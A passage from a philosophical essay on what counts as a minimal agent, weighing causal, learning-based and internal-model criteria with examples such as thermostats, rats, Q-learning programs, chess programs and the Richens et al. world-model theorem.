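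Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. Suppose a program has learned to play a video game, and somebody reverses the controls so that "left" moves the player right. A frozen policy keeps pressing the same buttons, and its score collapses. A learner still in training also does badly at first, but then learns to press the other buttons. The frozen policy fails the test on its own but passes if its training is counted as part of the system, because training with reversed controls would have produced a different policy. This test can distinguish the learner from its frozen policy even when both play identical games, which the predictive accounts could not do.

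### Crediting the maker

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. In a critique of their paper, Roman Leventov replied that most readers think of an agent as a physical thing. A thermostat together with its creation process is a strange sort of thing, since it includes both the device on a living-room wall and the work done in a design office years earlier.

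A worse problem is that nearly every artefact passes the test when its creation process is included. Designers would have made different spoons if people's hands were a different shape, so a spoon would count as an agent, even though the designers do all the adapting. Similarly, if a plumber chose one of two identical rocks to fit a pipe and the other rolled there by chance, only the chosen rock would pass when its history is included. This shows that the plumber is an agent, but it gives no reason to call either rock one.

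Everitt's replies partly answer this objection. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that both would be different if the species had evolved in a different world, so they reflect a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. He counted humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but said ants probably aren't. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

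The idea of a proper agent seems the right one for deciding what counts as an agent. It means testing whether each system, without help from its makers, would act differently if its actions had other effects. The rock, the calculator, the thermostat and the frozen policy fail this test, as do AlphaGo's policy network and the image classifier once their training is over. The reinforcement learner passes. The bacterium probably fails too, at least as a swimmer. If sugar became poisonous, the bacterium's chemistry would still carry it towards the sugar, although its descendants might evolve to avoid it. Anyone who agrees with Burge that single cells can act will find this test too strict.

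Inherited goals still matter for other purposes. A torpedo is not a proper agent, because it would miss if somebody wired its rudder backwards, but it can still sink the ship it is chasing. Kenton and colleagues include the creation process partly because they want to detect goal-directed behaviour, which can be dangerous whether or not the system can adapt by itself.

### Habits and principles

People do not always adapt either. People who know that a light switch in their house has been moved may still reach for the old place for weeks. Kenton and colleagues say only that humans would usually adapt if suitably informed.

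In a later essay, *Agency from a causal perspective*, some of the same researchers (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change compared with before, and how many kinds of change it can handle. They also distinguish timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. Following Dennett, they separate agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. By these measures, the people reaching for the old switch do adapt, but slowly.

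Some people never break a habit, but the algorithm labels particular decisions rather than whole people, so someone can fail the test for light switches and still pass it for almost everything else.

People who act on principle are a harder case. Suppose a witness in court tells the truth whatever the consequences. Experimenters can change the sentence, the reward or the danger to her family, and she still says the same thing. She is plainly an agent, and she acts for a reason. A defender of the definition can reply that her goal is for the court to hear the truth, and that she does adapt to this effect of her words, because she would speak French if the court understood only French. This reply works for the witness but not for someone who cared only about saying certain words, such as a prayer, and not about their effects. Leventov suggested that "consequentialist" would be a less confusing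 name than "agent" for the systems that Kenton and colleagues define. He may be right, in which case passing the test is good evidence of agency but not necessary for it.

### Which variables to include

The labels the algorithm assigns depend on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the diagram includes all three, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the goal. If the diagram leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each description reasonable and accept that the labels are relative to the choice of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to agency in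 general.

Even the number of agents the algorithm finds can depend on how detailed the diagram is. One common kind of reinforcement learner has two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed diagram, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor aims at high ratings from the critic and the critic aims at accurate predictions, so neither aims at reward. In a simpler diagram without the critic, the algorithm finds one agent, which does aim at reward.

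Kenton and colleagues thought that both diagrams were accurate but did not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by showing that every intervention in the simpler diagram corresponds to an intervention in the detailed diagram that has matching results. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, just as a company can pursue profit while its accountants pursue accurate books.

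But a clever choice of diagram can't turn just anything into an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that if the mechanisms of a system's parts never respond to anything, the system as a whole is not a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose policy changes in at least some circumstances. This result holds provided that the simpler diagram keeps all the information on which the supposed decision depends. Requiring the policy to change also excludes a rock that "maximises" a constant reward.

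Identifying the mechanisms is harder, because the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw the mouse's situation with or without a separate set of mechanisms. They regard the two drawings as essentially the same causal model, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has mechanisms.

Everitt answers by looking at repeated trials, which an appendix to the paper illustrates with a gambler who chooses between slot machines. Yesterday's choice and payout affect the gambler's policy today. If we leave yesterday out of the diagram, the machine's payout rate seems to affect today's policy directly, which gives the arrow that marks an agent. The ordinary variables are then what happens in a single round, and the mechanisms are what governs all the rounds. This division is natural for gamblers and mice. Leventov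 objects that people can change their policy after a single event, so a person's policy need not stay fixed even for one round.

### How the system finds out

The definition applies only if the system knows about the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes agents as systems that would adapt if they were "aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way". It treats this as a matter of how a system functions, not of what it experiences, so "aware" need not imply consciousness. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the formal models so that each agent responds only to the changes it can see. The extended models specify which changes those are but do not explain how an agent learns of them.

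A mouse can learn from repeated trials that its actions have new effects, and a person can be told. The chess program is harder to judge. Suppose the rules change how knights move. If nobody alters the program, it keeps planning with the old moves. If a programmer corrects its list of legal moves, the same search finds good moves under the new rules. This correction seems to inform the program, which would then pass the test. But an engineer could also reverse the wiring of a thermostat whose heater has started cooling the room, and call that informing the thermostat.

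One version of the test counts only what reaches a system through its own inputs while it is running. The mouse and the reinforcement learner still pass, and the thermostat still fails. An ordinary chess program now fails too, although one that could read the new rules and plan with them would pass.

A small addition would let the thermostat pass. Suppose it checks the room temperature after every five minutes of running the heater and reverses its rule if the temperature has fallen. If the heater starts to cool the room, this thermostat detects the change by itself and stops making the room colder. The rule it follows has changed, but the program that checks and reverses the rule has not, so whether its policy has changed depends on which of these we call the policy. The same is true of a reinforcement learner, whose policy changes while its training procedure stays the same. If the learner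 counts as adapting, it is hard to see why this thermostat should not, even though it can learn only one thing.

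## Selecting actions and learning from their results

A thermostat that reverses its rule after cooling the room has learned from the results of its own behaviour. Several philosophers think this kind of learning separates agents from devices. Their arguments rely on action selection. A system selects an action when it produces one of several available outputs because of what that output tends to bring about.

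A system can vary its output without selecting actions. A roulette wheel can stop on any of 37 numbers, but the consequences of stopping on a number don't affect where it stops. A system also has little to select if every option has the same result, as when two levers deliver the same food equally often. Liljeholm, in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, suggests that "instrumental divergence", roughly how much the results of the available actions differ, could serve as an index of agency.

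The thermostat is a less clear case. It switches the heater on in a cold room because this warms the room, but an engineer who knew what heaters do wired it that way. Most of the dispute about learning is over whether the system must select its actions itself or whether its designer can do it.

### The rat and the scarlet gilia

Fred Dretske began with a contrast much like the one in Frankfurt's spider example. He counted a rat's lever press as behaviour because the main cause of the movement is inside the rat. If an experimenter pushes the rat's paw down, the movement is not the rat's behaviour, because its main cause is outside the rat. But an internal cause is not enough for agency, since a thermostat's switch is also inside the thermostat. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he therefore asked why an internal state produces one movement and not another.

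Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his question with a friend's garage door that opens when it gets warm. The triggering cause is the warmth, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the friend connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in hot weather.

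Suppose that pressing a lever gives a rat food, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain occurs whenever the light is on, and at first this state has no effect on its paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the brain state makes the rat press. The structuring cause is the rat's own experience of getting food by pressing the lever when the light is on, whereas a thermostat's structuring cause is somebody else's plan.

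Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

An output is an action if an internal state causes it through the connection that learning established, and a system is an agent if it performs actions. Dretske thought that the internal state then amounts to a belief, so thought governs the behaviour. He wrote in a 1999 paper on machines, plants and animals that "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*).

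Dretske's plant was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers turn paler during the season. In *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, Paige and Whitham found that the change coincides with the departure of the plant's hummingbird pollinators, and that paler flowers attract the remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth. Botanists say that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected that it would change colour whether or not doing so attracted them.

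That is true of a single plant but probably not of the species. Paige and Whitham found that plants that changed colour reproduced more successfully than those that did not, so the change might die out if it stopped attracting moths. Dennett asked Dretske why the connection between state and behaviour has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying because it assumes that they are not agents without explaining why.

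A better answer is to compare what individuals do when the results change. If the food stops coming, the rat eventually stops pressing. A gilia in a valley without hawkmoths still turns pale. The rat can therefore change its own behaviour because of the results, while in the gilia such a change can appear only in its descendants.

Dretske's claim about belief faces separate objections. Lockery and Stich describe a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul, and then also avoids viceroys, which look the same but taste fine. The bird's internal state correlates with foul monarchs, with all monarchs, and with monarchs and viceroys together, and they argue that Dretske's theory gives no good way to choose which of these the bird's belief is about. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that the state becomes a belief only once it already controls the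 movement, so its being a belief cannot explain how it got that control. Both objections seem strong, but a minimal criterion for agency can require learning without requiring belief.

In 1993 Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be learned and anything artificial is built in. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) replied that engineers could load a machine with states that come to represent things only once the machine is in use. A simpler reply is that engineers can build a machine that learns.

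### No agency without learning

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) defends the thesis "No Agency Without Learning", which does not require agents to have beliefs or reasons. Räz argues that an agent must control what it does, and that this requires owning the mechanism that produces its behaviour. It comes to own that mechanism by learning. Räz accepts that newborn babies are therefore not yet agents. They become agents by acting on the world and noticing how it responds.

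The argument uses a simple learning program in a game with an attacker and a defender. The attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, then moves one step. The program plays the defender and blocks the attack if it moves the same way. It starts with no information about what the arrows mean, so each response to an arrow has an initial weight of 1, and the program moves left or right with equal probability. In the simplest version, every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the response that produced it. After one successful block, the program repeats that response to that arrow with probability 2/3. After eight, the probability is 9/10.

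Räz compares this program with two others. One has the correct responses wired in by its designer, so it blocks every attack from the start. The other moves at random and never learns, so it blocks half of them. Neither owns its mechanism, because the designer determines what the first does and chance determines what the second does. The learning program does not own its mechanism in the first few rounds either, and Räz does not count those early moves as actions. Later its probabilities come from its own interactions with the attacker, and its moves become very rudimentary actions.

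If the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, the wired program fails every time from then on, whereas the learning program can recover. It recovers faster if its old weights fade over time, but then it never blocks quite as reliably.

Learning gives the program an ability that the wired program lacks, but it is less clear whether learning also gives it ownership. The designer chose the learning rule too, as Räz acknowledges. Räz proposes programs that can modify more of their own structure, but some rule must govern those modifications, and the program cannot have learned every rule it uses. People did not choose how their brains learn either. If an agent can own a learning rule it was born with, it can presumably own other inborn mechanisms.

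Learning also does not free a system from outside control. The designer no longer sets the responses directly, but whoever sets the rewards still strongly influences them. If someone rewarded the defender for moving the wrong way, it would soon learn to do so.

### What the image classifier lacks

Butlin accepts that agents must learn but argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 network trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

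Suppose a pattern of activity in the network comes to occur when the picture shows a panda. Training preserves the connection between this pattern and the label "panda" because the pattern is correlated with pandas. AlexNet thus meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal. Like a heart, it has a function but is not an agent.

Lockery and Stich describe what is in effect an animal version of this case. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters repeatedly pair a touch at one spot with a shock to the tail, the slug later withdraws its gill more strongly when touched there. Lockery and Stich argue that this fits Dretske's pattern as well as the rat does. But the shock comes whatever the slug does with its gill, so the slug has learned that a shock goes with the touch, not what withdrawing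 its gill achieves.

Butlin's "instrumental view" therefore adds a condition. On this view, a system is an agent if and only if it has come to match some of its outputs to its inputs, at least partly by learning, and the process that produced this matching was sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it contributes to later success, for example by making a later reward available. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

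Reinforcement learning meets this condition and supervised learning does not, because only a reinforcement learner's outputs help determine what it encounters next.

### One point now or five later

In a small example, a program chooses between two actions, A and B. A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. B gives no reward but leads to a second situation, where the only action, C, gives a reward of 5. The program multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

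A common method called Q-learning can discover this without a map of the situations. The program stores an estimated value for each action and corrects the estimate after each try by

reward + 0.9 × (best estimated value in the next situation) − old estimate.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and each correction applies in full. The first time the program tries A, its estimate for A rises to 1. The first time it tries B, its estimate for B stays at 0, because B gives no reward and the estimate for C is still 0. The program then performs C, receives 5, and raises its estimate for C to 5. The next time it tries B, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. This correction passes credit for the reward back from C to B, and from then on the program prefers B to A.

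The program has to try B twice, although A looks better after the first try. A program that always took the best-looking option could settle on A and never find out that B is better. Reinforcement learners therefore usually try other options now and then.

A program trained only on the immediate score values A at 1 and B at 0, so it chooses A. A reinforcement learner with a discount factor below 0.2 also chooses A, because B's 5 points one step later are worth less to it than A's 1 point now. Sensitivity to later results is therefore a matter of degree, and it disappears at a discount factor of 0.

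Butlin's view seems too strict about programs that solve "bandit problems", in which a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns which pays best. Butlin holds that these programs are not generally agents, because their choices never change the situation they face next. But they do choose a machine because of what it pays, and they can adapt if the payouts change. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a gambler with the same problem is an agent. Dretske's rat, which gets its food as soon as it presses the lever, is in much the same position while it is there. Butlin could reply that the rat also learns longer sequences of actions elsewhere. Still, we can exclude AlexNet without excluding the gambler, because AlexNet's training procedure supplies the right answer whatever AlexNet does, whereas the gambler has to act to find out what an action brings.

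### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

An animal that learns from the results of its actions does not necessarily consider those results when it acts. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made the rats ill afterwards, so that they came to dislike the pellets. When these rats went back to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned this dislike.

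The lever delivered nothing during this last test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make them ill. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, a narrower use of the term than in the accounts based on feedback or prediction. Adams also found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing about as often as if they still wanted the pellets, because pressing had become a habit.

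Reinforcement learning has a similar division. A model-free learner, such as the Q-learning program, stores only how good each action has been. A model-based learner also learns what each action leads to and uses this to look ahead. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* recounts that the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, compares model-free learning to habitual behaviour and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour.

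The example with A and B shows why. Suppose that C stops giving a reward after training. The Q-learning program still has a value of 4.5 stored for B, so it chooses B again, gets no reward from C, and lowers its estimate for C to 0. Its estimate for B is still 4.5, so it chooses B once more before that estimate falls to 0. Once a model-based program has observed that C gives no reward, it can immediately calculate that B is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and choose A.

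In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. This fits the view that reasons are facts that favour an action. When C stops producing rewards, that fact favours A, and the model-based program chooses A because its model includes that fact. Facts about C affect the model-free program's choice only through values it stored earlier. But Dung's worry about the brain's motor calculations still applies, because looking ahead does not by itself make something a reason for the system.

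Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, attribute a kind of intention even to model-free learners and compare it to the fast, automatic thinking psychologists call System 1. We don't need to attribute intention to the habitual rat to count it as an agent. It presses the lever because pressing brought food in the past, which is enough for action selection even if the rat no longer wants the food.

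### Four tests of the learning condition

The hand-written chess program from the standard list has never learned anything. Its programmer supplied the rules, the search procedure and the method of scoring positions. It is therefore not an agent for Dretske, Räz or Butlin. Butlin says that programs that plan with a model supplied by somebody else have little autonomy. Yet the program chooses each move because of where that move could lead, which is a clear case of action selection. It is also odd that looking ahead should raise a learner from minimal agency to acting for reasons but not help a chess program qualify as an agent. Butlin's conclusion is less strict than his definition, since it requires only that an agent's dispositions come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value, and the chess program arguably meets that condition.

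Few people would call the clicking of a headless moth an action, and the lack of selection among alternatives explains this better than the lack of learning. The dogbane tiger moth answers the ultrasonic calls of bats with a rapid series of clicks. Fullard, in *Cephalic influences on a defensive behaviour in the dogbane tiger moth*, found that headless moths still respond as quickly and to sounds as faint as before, although they click for less time. This reflex seems to support the learning condition because it is innate, but it also involves no selection, since one kind of sound sets off one kind of response. The conditioned gill reflex of the sea slug does involve learning, and it is not much more like an action.

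Other innate behaviour fits the learning condition badly. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* describes female sticklebacks that respond correctly to a male's red belly without having had a chance to learn what it means. If a young spider can walk without learning to, the learning condition also implies that it is not acting when it walks. That conflicts with Frankfurt's observation that the spider moves its own legs. A defender could say that the spider is behaving rather than acting, but the difference Frankfurt pointed out does not seem to depend on whether the spider has practised.

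A frozen policy learned in the past but can no longer learn. Taken alone, it fails the causal test, but Butlin counts it as an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He rejects defining agents by their present capacity to learn, which would count a new learner as an agent before it had learned anything. On his view, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and remains one after training stops. A program trained by supervised learning to imitate that learner move for move is not an agent, because its own training did not depend on the results of its moves.

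The last test case is an exact copy of a trained system, where the copy has never learned anything itself. Engineers make such copies whenever they install a trained network on another machine. Butlin's definition can include them, because the original's training still explains what they do. Räz's argument is harder to extend to them, because a copy did not acquire its own mechanism. If that disqualifies copies, the original is an agent and its installed copies are not, even though they all work in exactly the same way.

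A copy that arises by chance is also a harder case for Butlin. The example philosophers use is Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by accident. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Ludwig has the opposite intuition, that we would still comfortably explain what a person did by his reasons even if he had existed for only five minutes. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, seeks a middle position in which Swampman's states can come to have content, but only if the underlying structures persist for a causal reason that gives them a function.

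Butlin gives two arguments that a system's history helps determine whether it is an agent. First, an agent's activity can succeed or fail by a non-arbitrary standard, and a history of learning supplies that standard. A reinforcement learner repeats actions because they led to more reward, so getting more reward is the purpose of its actions. Second, neither AlexNet nor a trained game-playing network does much reasoning when it produces an output, so it is hard to distinguish them by their present operation alone.

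These arguments work for systems that only react. Suppose somebody types random numbers into an untrained copy of the Q-learning program, happens to enter 1 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C, and switches off its learning. The program chooses B, but the 5 points that follow don't help explain why, just as with the rock that happens to fit the pipe. The trained program has the same numbers because of what B led to. So whether a frozen, model-free policy produces an output because of that output's results depends entirely on the policy's history.

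They do not work for systems that look ahead. If a chance copy of the model-based program also includes its search procedure, it compares what A and B lead to and chooses B because of the difference. The way it scores outcomes already gives it a standard of success, whether or not it has a past. The same holds for the chess program. If the chance copy can also learn, it will adapt to new results just as the original does. Butlin and Räz would have to say that it gradually becomes an agent as it gains experience, even if the experience only confirms its numbers and doesn't change how it works.

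Learning is therefore not necessary for agency, though learning from the results of one's own outputs is strong evidence of it. The results of a minimal agent's outputs must help explain why it produces them, through either learning or looking ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and says that the essential property of agents is the ability to model the outcomes of their actions. That would include the chess program but exclude the Q-learning program, which learns to give up one point for five without modeling where B leads.

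## Whether an agent needs an internal model

Requiring agents to have a model would include the chess program and exclude the Q-learning program, but whether simpler systems qualify depends on what counts as a model. Engineers use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), "world model" can mean a model that predicts how things will change, a video generator or a learned simulator.

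### Models that only sort

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions with it. They want a definition without mental terms that physicists could apply, for example, to the "observer" in quantum mechanics. The system must organise information as well as store it, but any sorting of inputs into categories counts as organising, and so as a model.

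One ranking orders agents by the complexity of their models. At the lowest level, a system only sorts what it receives. At the next level, its internal models feed back into each other. At the highest, it stores past patterns and weighs them when something new happens. It may also imagine situations it has never met and prepare for them.

The metal strip in a simple thermostat seems to reach the lowest level. It bends as the room warms and straightens as the room cools, so it classifies the room as warm or cold. That classification turns the heater on or off, which affects the temperature the strip responds to next.

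The definition is meant to exclude anything without parts, because it would have no internal structure for organising information. That should rule out elementary particles. But Barzegar and colleagues concede that, counterintuitively, even a single electron could in principle qualify, because it has both a position and a spin and might categorise its surroundings by them. Whether something qualifies also depends on how it is described, since an atom can qualify as a collection of particles but not as a single unit.

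Proponents of this account answer the objection that it is too minimal by saying that its higher levels can add whatever else traditional accounts require. Those levels help to rank agents, but not to decide where agency begins. A puddle freezes on some nights and not others, and whether it freezes affects what happens to the next cyclist. So if the strip counts as sorting rooms by temperature, the puddle also counts as sorting nights by temperature.

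Barzegar and colleagues tie representation to use, so one could argue that the strip's sorting differs from the puddle's because it helps the thermostat do something. But that difference depends on the thermostat having a goal, and feedback already explains the goal without reference to models.

### What good control requires

A system may need a more substantial model to pursue a goal well. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published what they considered a proof that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system.

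*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way, not at random. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model, but the response could be the same for every state. By this reasoning, a lid that keeps rain out of a barrel would be a model of the weather, even though it does the same thing in all weather. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

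Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice is evidence of which option is more likely to work.

The proof uses such choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose the mouse on ice could follow instructions, and we want to know how often it ends up on the side it heads for. We tell it to head right on 20 occasions, and it can succeed either by ending up on the right at most r times or by doing so more than r times. Its first move must show which of these it is aiming for. If the true probability is 0.75, it has a 62% chance of ending up on the right more than 14 times but only a 41% chance of doing so more than 15 times. A mouse that always picks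 the better option therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 15, and dividing 15 by 20 gives the true probability of 0.75.

Doing this for every state, action and result produces a table of what each action is likely to lead to, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
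- The agent observes the whole state and has at least two possible actions.
- Given the same goal and history, it always does the same thing.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If p is the true probability of some result, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is then wrong by at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

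If p = 0.75 and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.065 with 100 sub-goals and 0.0065 with 10,000. The last assumption is demanding, but the method can work without it. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error shrank as the agents learned to manage longer sequences.

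Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. Strangely, the theorem now covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent still has to choose the more promising option at the start, and this choice reveals the probabilities. After its first move, it can do no better than wander at random, and it may reach its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, because an agent that sees nothing then doesn't need any knowledge of its environment.

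None of this applies to a system with a single goal. A thermostat has a range of temperatures, but nobody can tell it to warm the room and then cool it, or to choose the easier of two tasks. AlphaGo's policy network is much more capable, but its only goal is to win. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Nobody could work out even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices, however good they were.

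The theorem shows that someone who questioned the agent for long enough could reconstruct a model from its answers, but it does not show that the agent has a part that represents the environment, or that it uses such a part to plan.

### Internal states as beliefs

A one-goal controller may still have internal states that we can interpret as beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out when such an interpretation is consistent. An observer assigns each state of a machine a belief, which is a set of probabilities for some hidden fact, and assigns the machine a model of how that fact produces its inputs. Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state's belief must follow by Bayes' rule from the old belief and the input.

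One example is a machine that only counts. It adds 1 for one kind of input, say heads, and subtracts 1 for the other, tails. We can interpret the count as a belief about which of two bent coins is being tossed, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands tails three times in four. Heads is three times as likely with the first coin, so a count of k stands for odds of 3^k to 1 in favour of that coin. A count of 2 means 90% confidence in the first coin. Another heads raises this to 96%, as Bayes' rule requires.

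If we assume instead that the coins favour one side nine times in ten, the same count of 2 stands for odds of 81 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is only one possibility to believe in. A non-trivial interpretation requires that some inputs rule out some changes of state, but this condition is easy to meet. For example, a thermostat is always in its "cold" state after a cold reading, so if we assume that readings are never wrong, we can interpret that state as certainty that the room is cold.

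Virgo and colleagues call a machine with such an interpretation a "reasoner", because it isn't required to act on its beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds that requirement by treating a machine as a rational agent if its beliefs update correctly and its outputs are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. But McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in a related paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. They study what it means to treat something as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs more.

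The 2025 paper by Virgo and colleagues repairs the good regulator theorem using simpler beliefs of this kind, which only rule situations in or out, without assigning probabilities. If a system keeps things within the desired limits, an observer can always interpret its states as beliefs about its environment that update correctly and imply that the goal is met.

The toy room shows how little a system needs to have beliefs under this theorem. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25 °C. Once the room has settled, the thermostat's heater is on from 19.7 to 20 °C and off from 20 to 20.3 °C. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in the lower band and "off" as the belief that it is in the upper one. These beliefs stay true because a minute of heating moves the room from the lower band to the upper, and a minute without heating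 moves it back. A timer that starts in step with this cycle goes through the same two states in the same two bands, so by this theorem it has the same beliefs, although it never measures anything.

Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers even a doorstop, whose single state stands for one unchanging belief. They call this model trivial and contrast it with the model they would ascribe to a detective, whose beliefs change with the evidence. That distinction is sensible, but it does not exclude the timer, whose supposed beliefs change every minute even though the temperature has no way to affect them.

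### Memory and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a condition that does not depend on the observer. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs also matter, but the rule that produces their output is fixed. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes because of the system's own earlier outputs. Leaving out random noise,

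output = T(input), and next T = G(T, output),

where T is the current rule and G determines how it changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

To measure this, they feed a system a regularly varying signal and plot its output against its input. The points fall on straight lines if the system has no memory and form a loop if it does, because its output then depends on what came before. If the rule is changing, the loop drifts. They also track how strongly the output responds and how far it lags behind the input. A simulated memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it received earlier, kept retracing one loop. When they simulated a version that adjusted its own sensitivity, the loop drifted.

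They classify the thermostat inconsistently. They put it in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold, but they also list a simple on-off thermostat as an example of Class II. The simulation does not settle the matter, because the simulated device is really a timer that switches at fixed intervals whatever its input. Many real thermostats turn the heater on at, say, 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, so what they do at 20 °C depends on what happened before. This is a form of memory, which would put them in Class II. Kagan and colleagues would not count a thermostat in either class as an agent.

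The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more, but it depends on what we call the rule, as does the verdict on the thermostat that reverses its own rule. If we count T as part of the internal state, the only rule left is G, which is fixed, so the system moves down to Class II. The plots fit both descriptions, since a slowly changing state also makes the loop drift. Kagan and colleagues criticise other accounts for inferring agency from outward behaviour, but their own measurements also compare only inputs and outputs.

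It is also doubtful that the condition is necessary. A chess program that never changes its rules does not meet it, although the program clearly selects its actions. A river, however, may meet the condition, because rain makes it flow, the flow deepens its bed, and the deeper bed changes how the river responds to the next rain.

### Too thin or too thick

Requiring an agent to have an internal model excludes almost nothing if a system can meet the requirement just by sorting inputs, or by having states that somebody can interpret as beliefs. A thermostat would then qualify, and a puddle or an electron might too.

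If an agent must instead have a model that predicts the results of its actions, the chess program qualifies, but the bacterium, the Q-learning program and probably AlphaGo's policy network do not. These three mostly react to their current situation, yet they pursue their goals well, and the policy network passed the predictive test for agency. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that can keep sensing its surroundings may not need an internal copy of them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that this works for an agent with many long-range goals, but a minimal agent needs only one goal, which may be simple. Such an agent does not need a predictive model, though having one can make it more versatile and perhaps able to act for reasons.

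## Being a self-maintaining individual with its own norms

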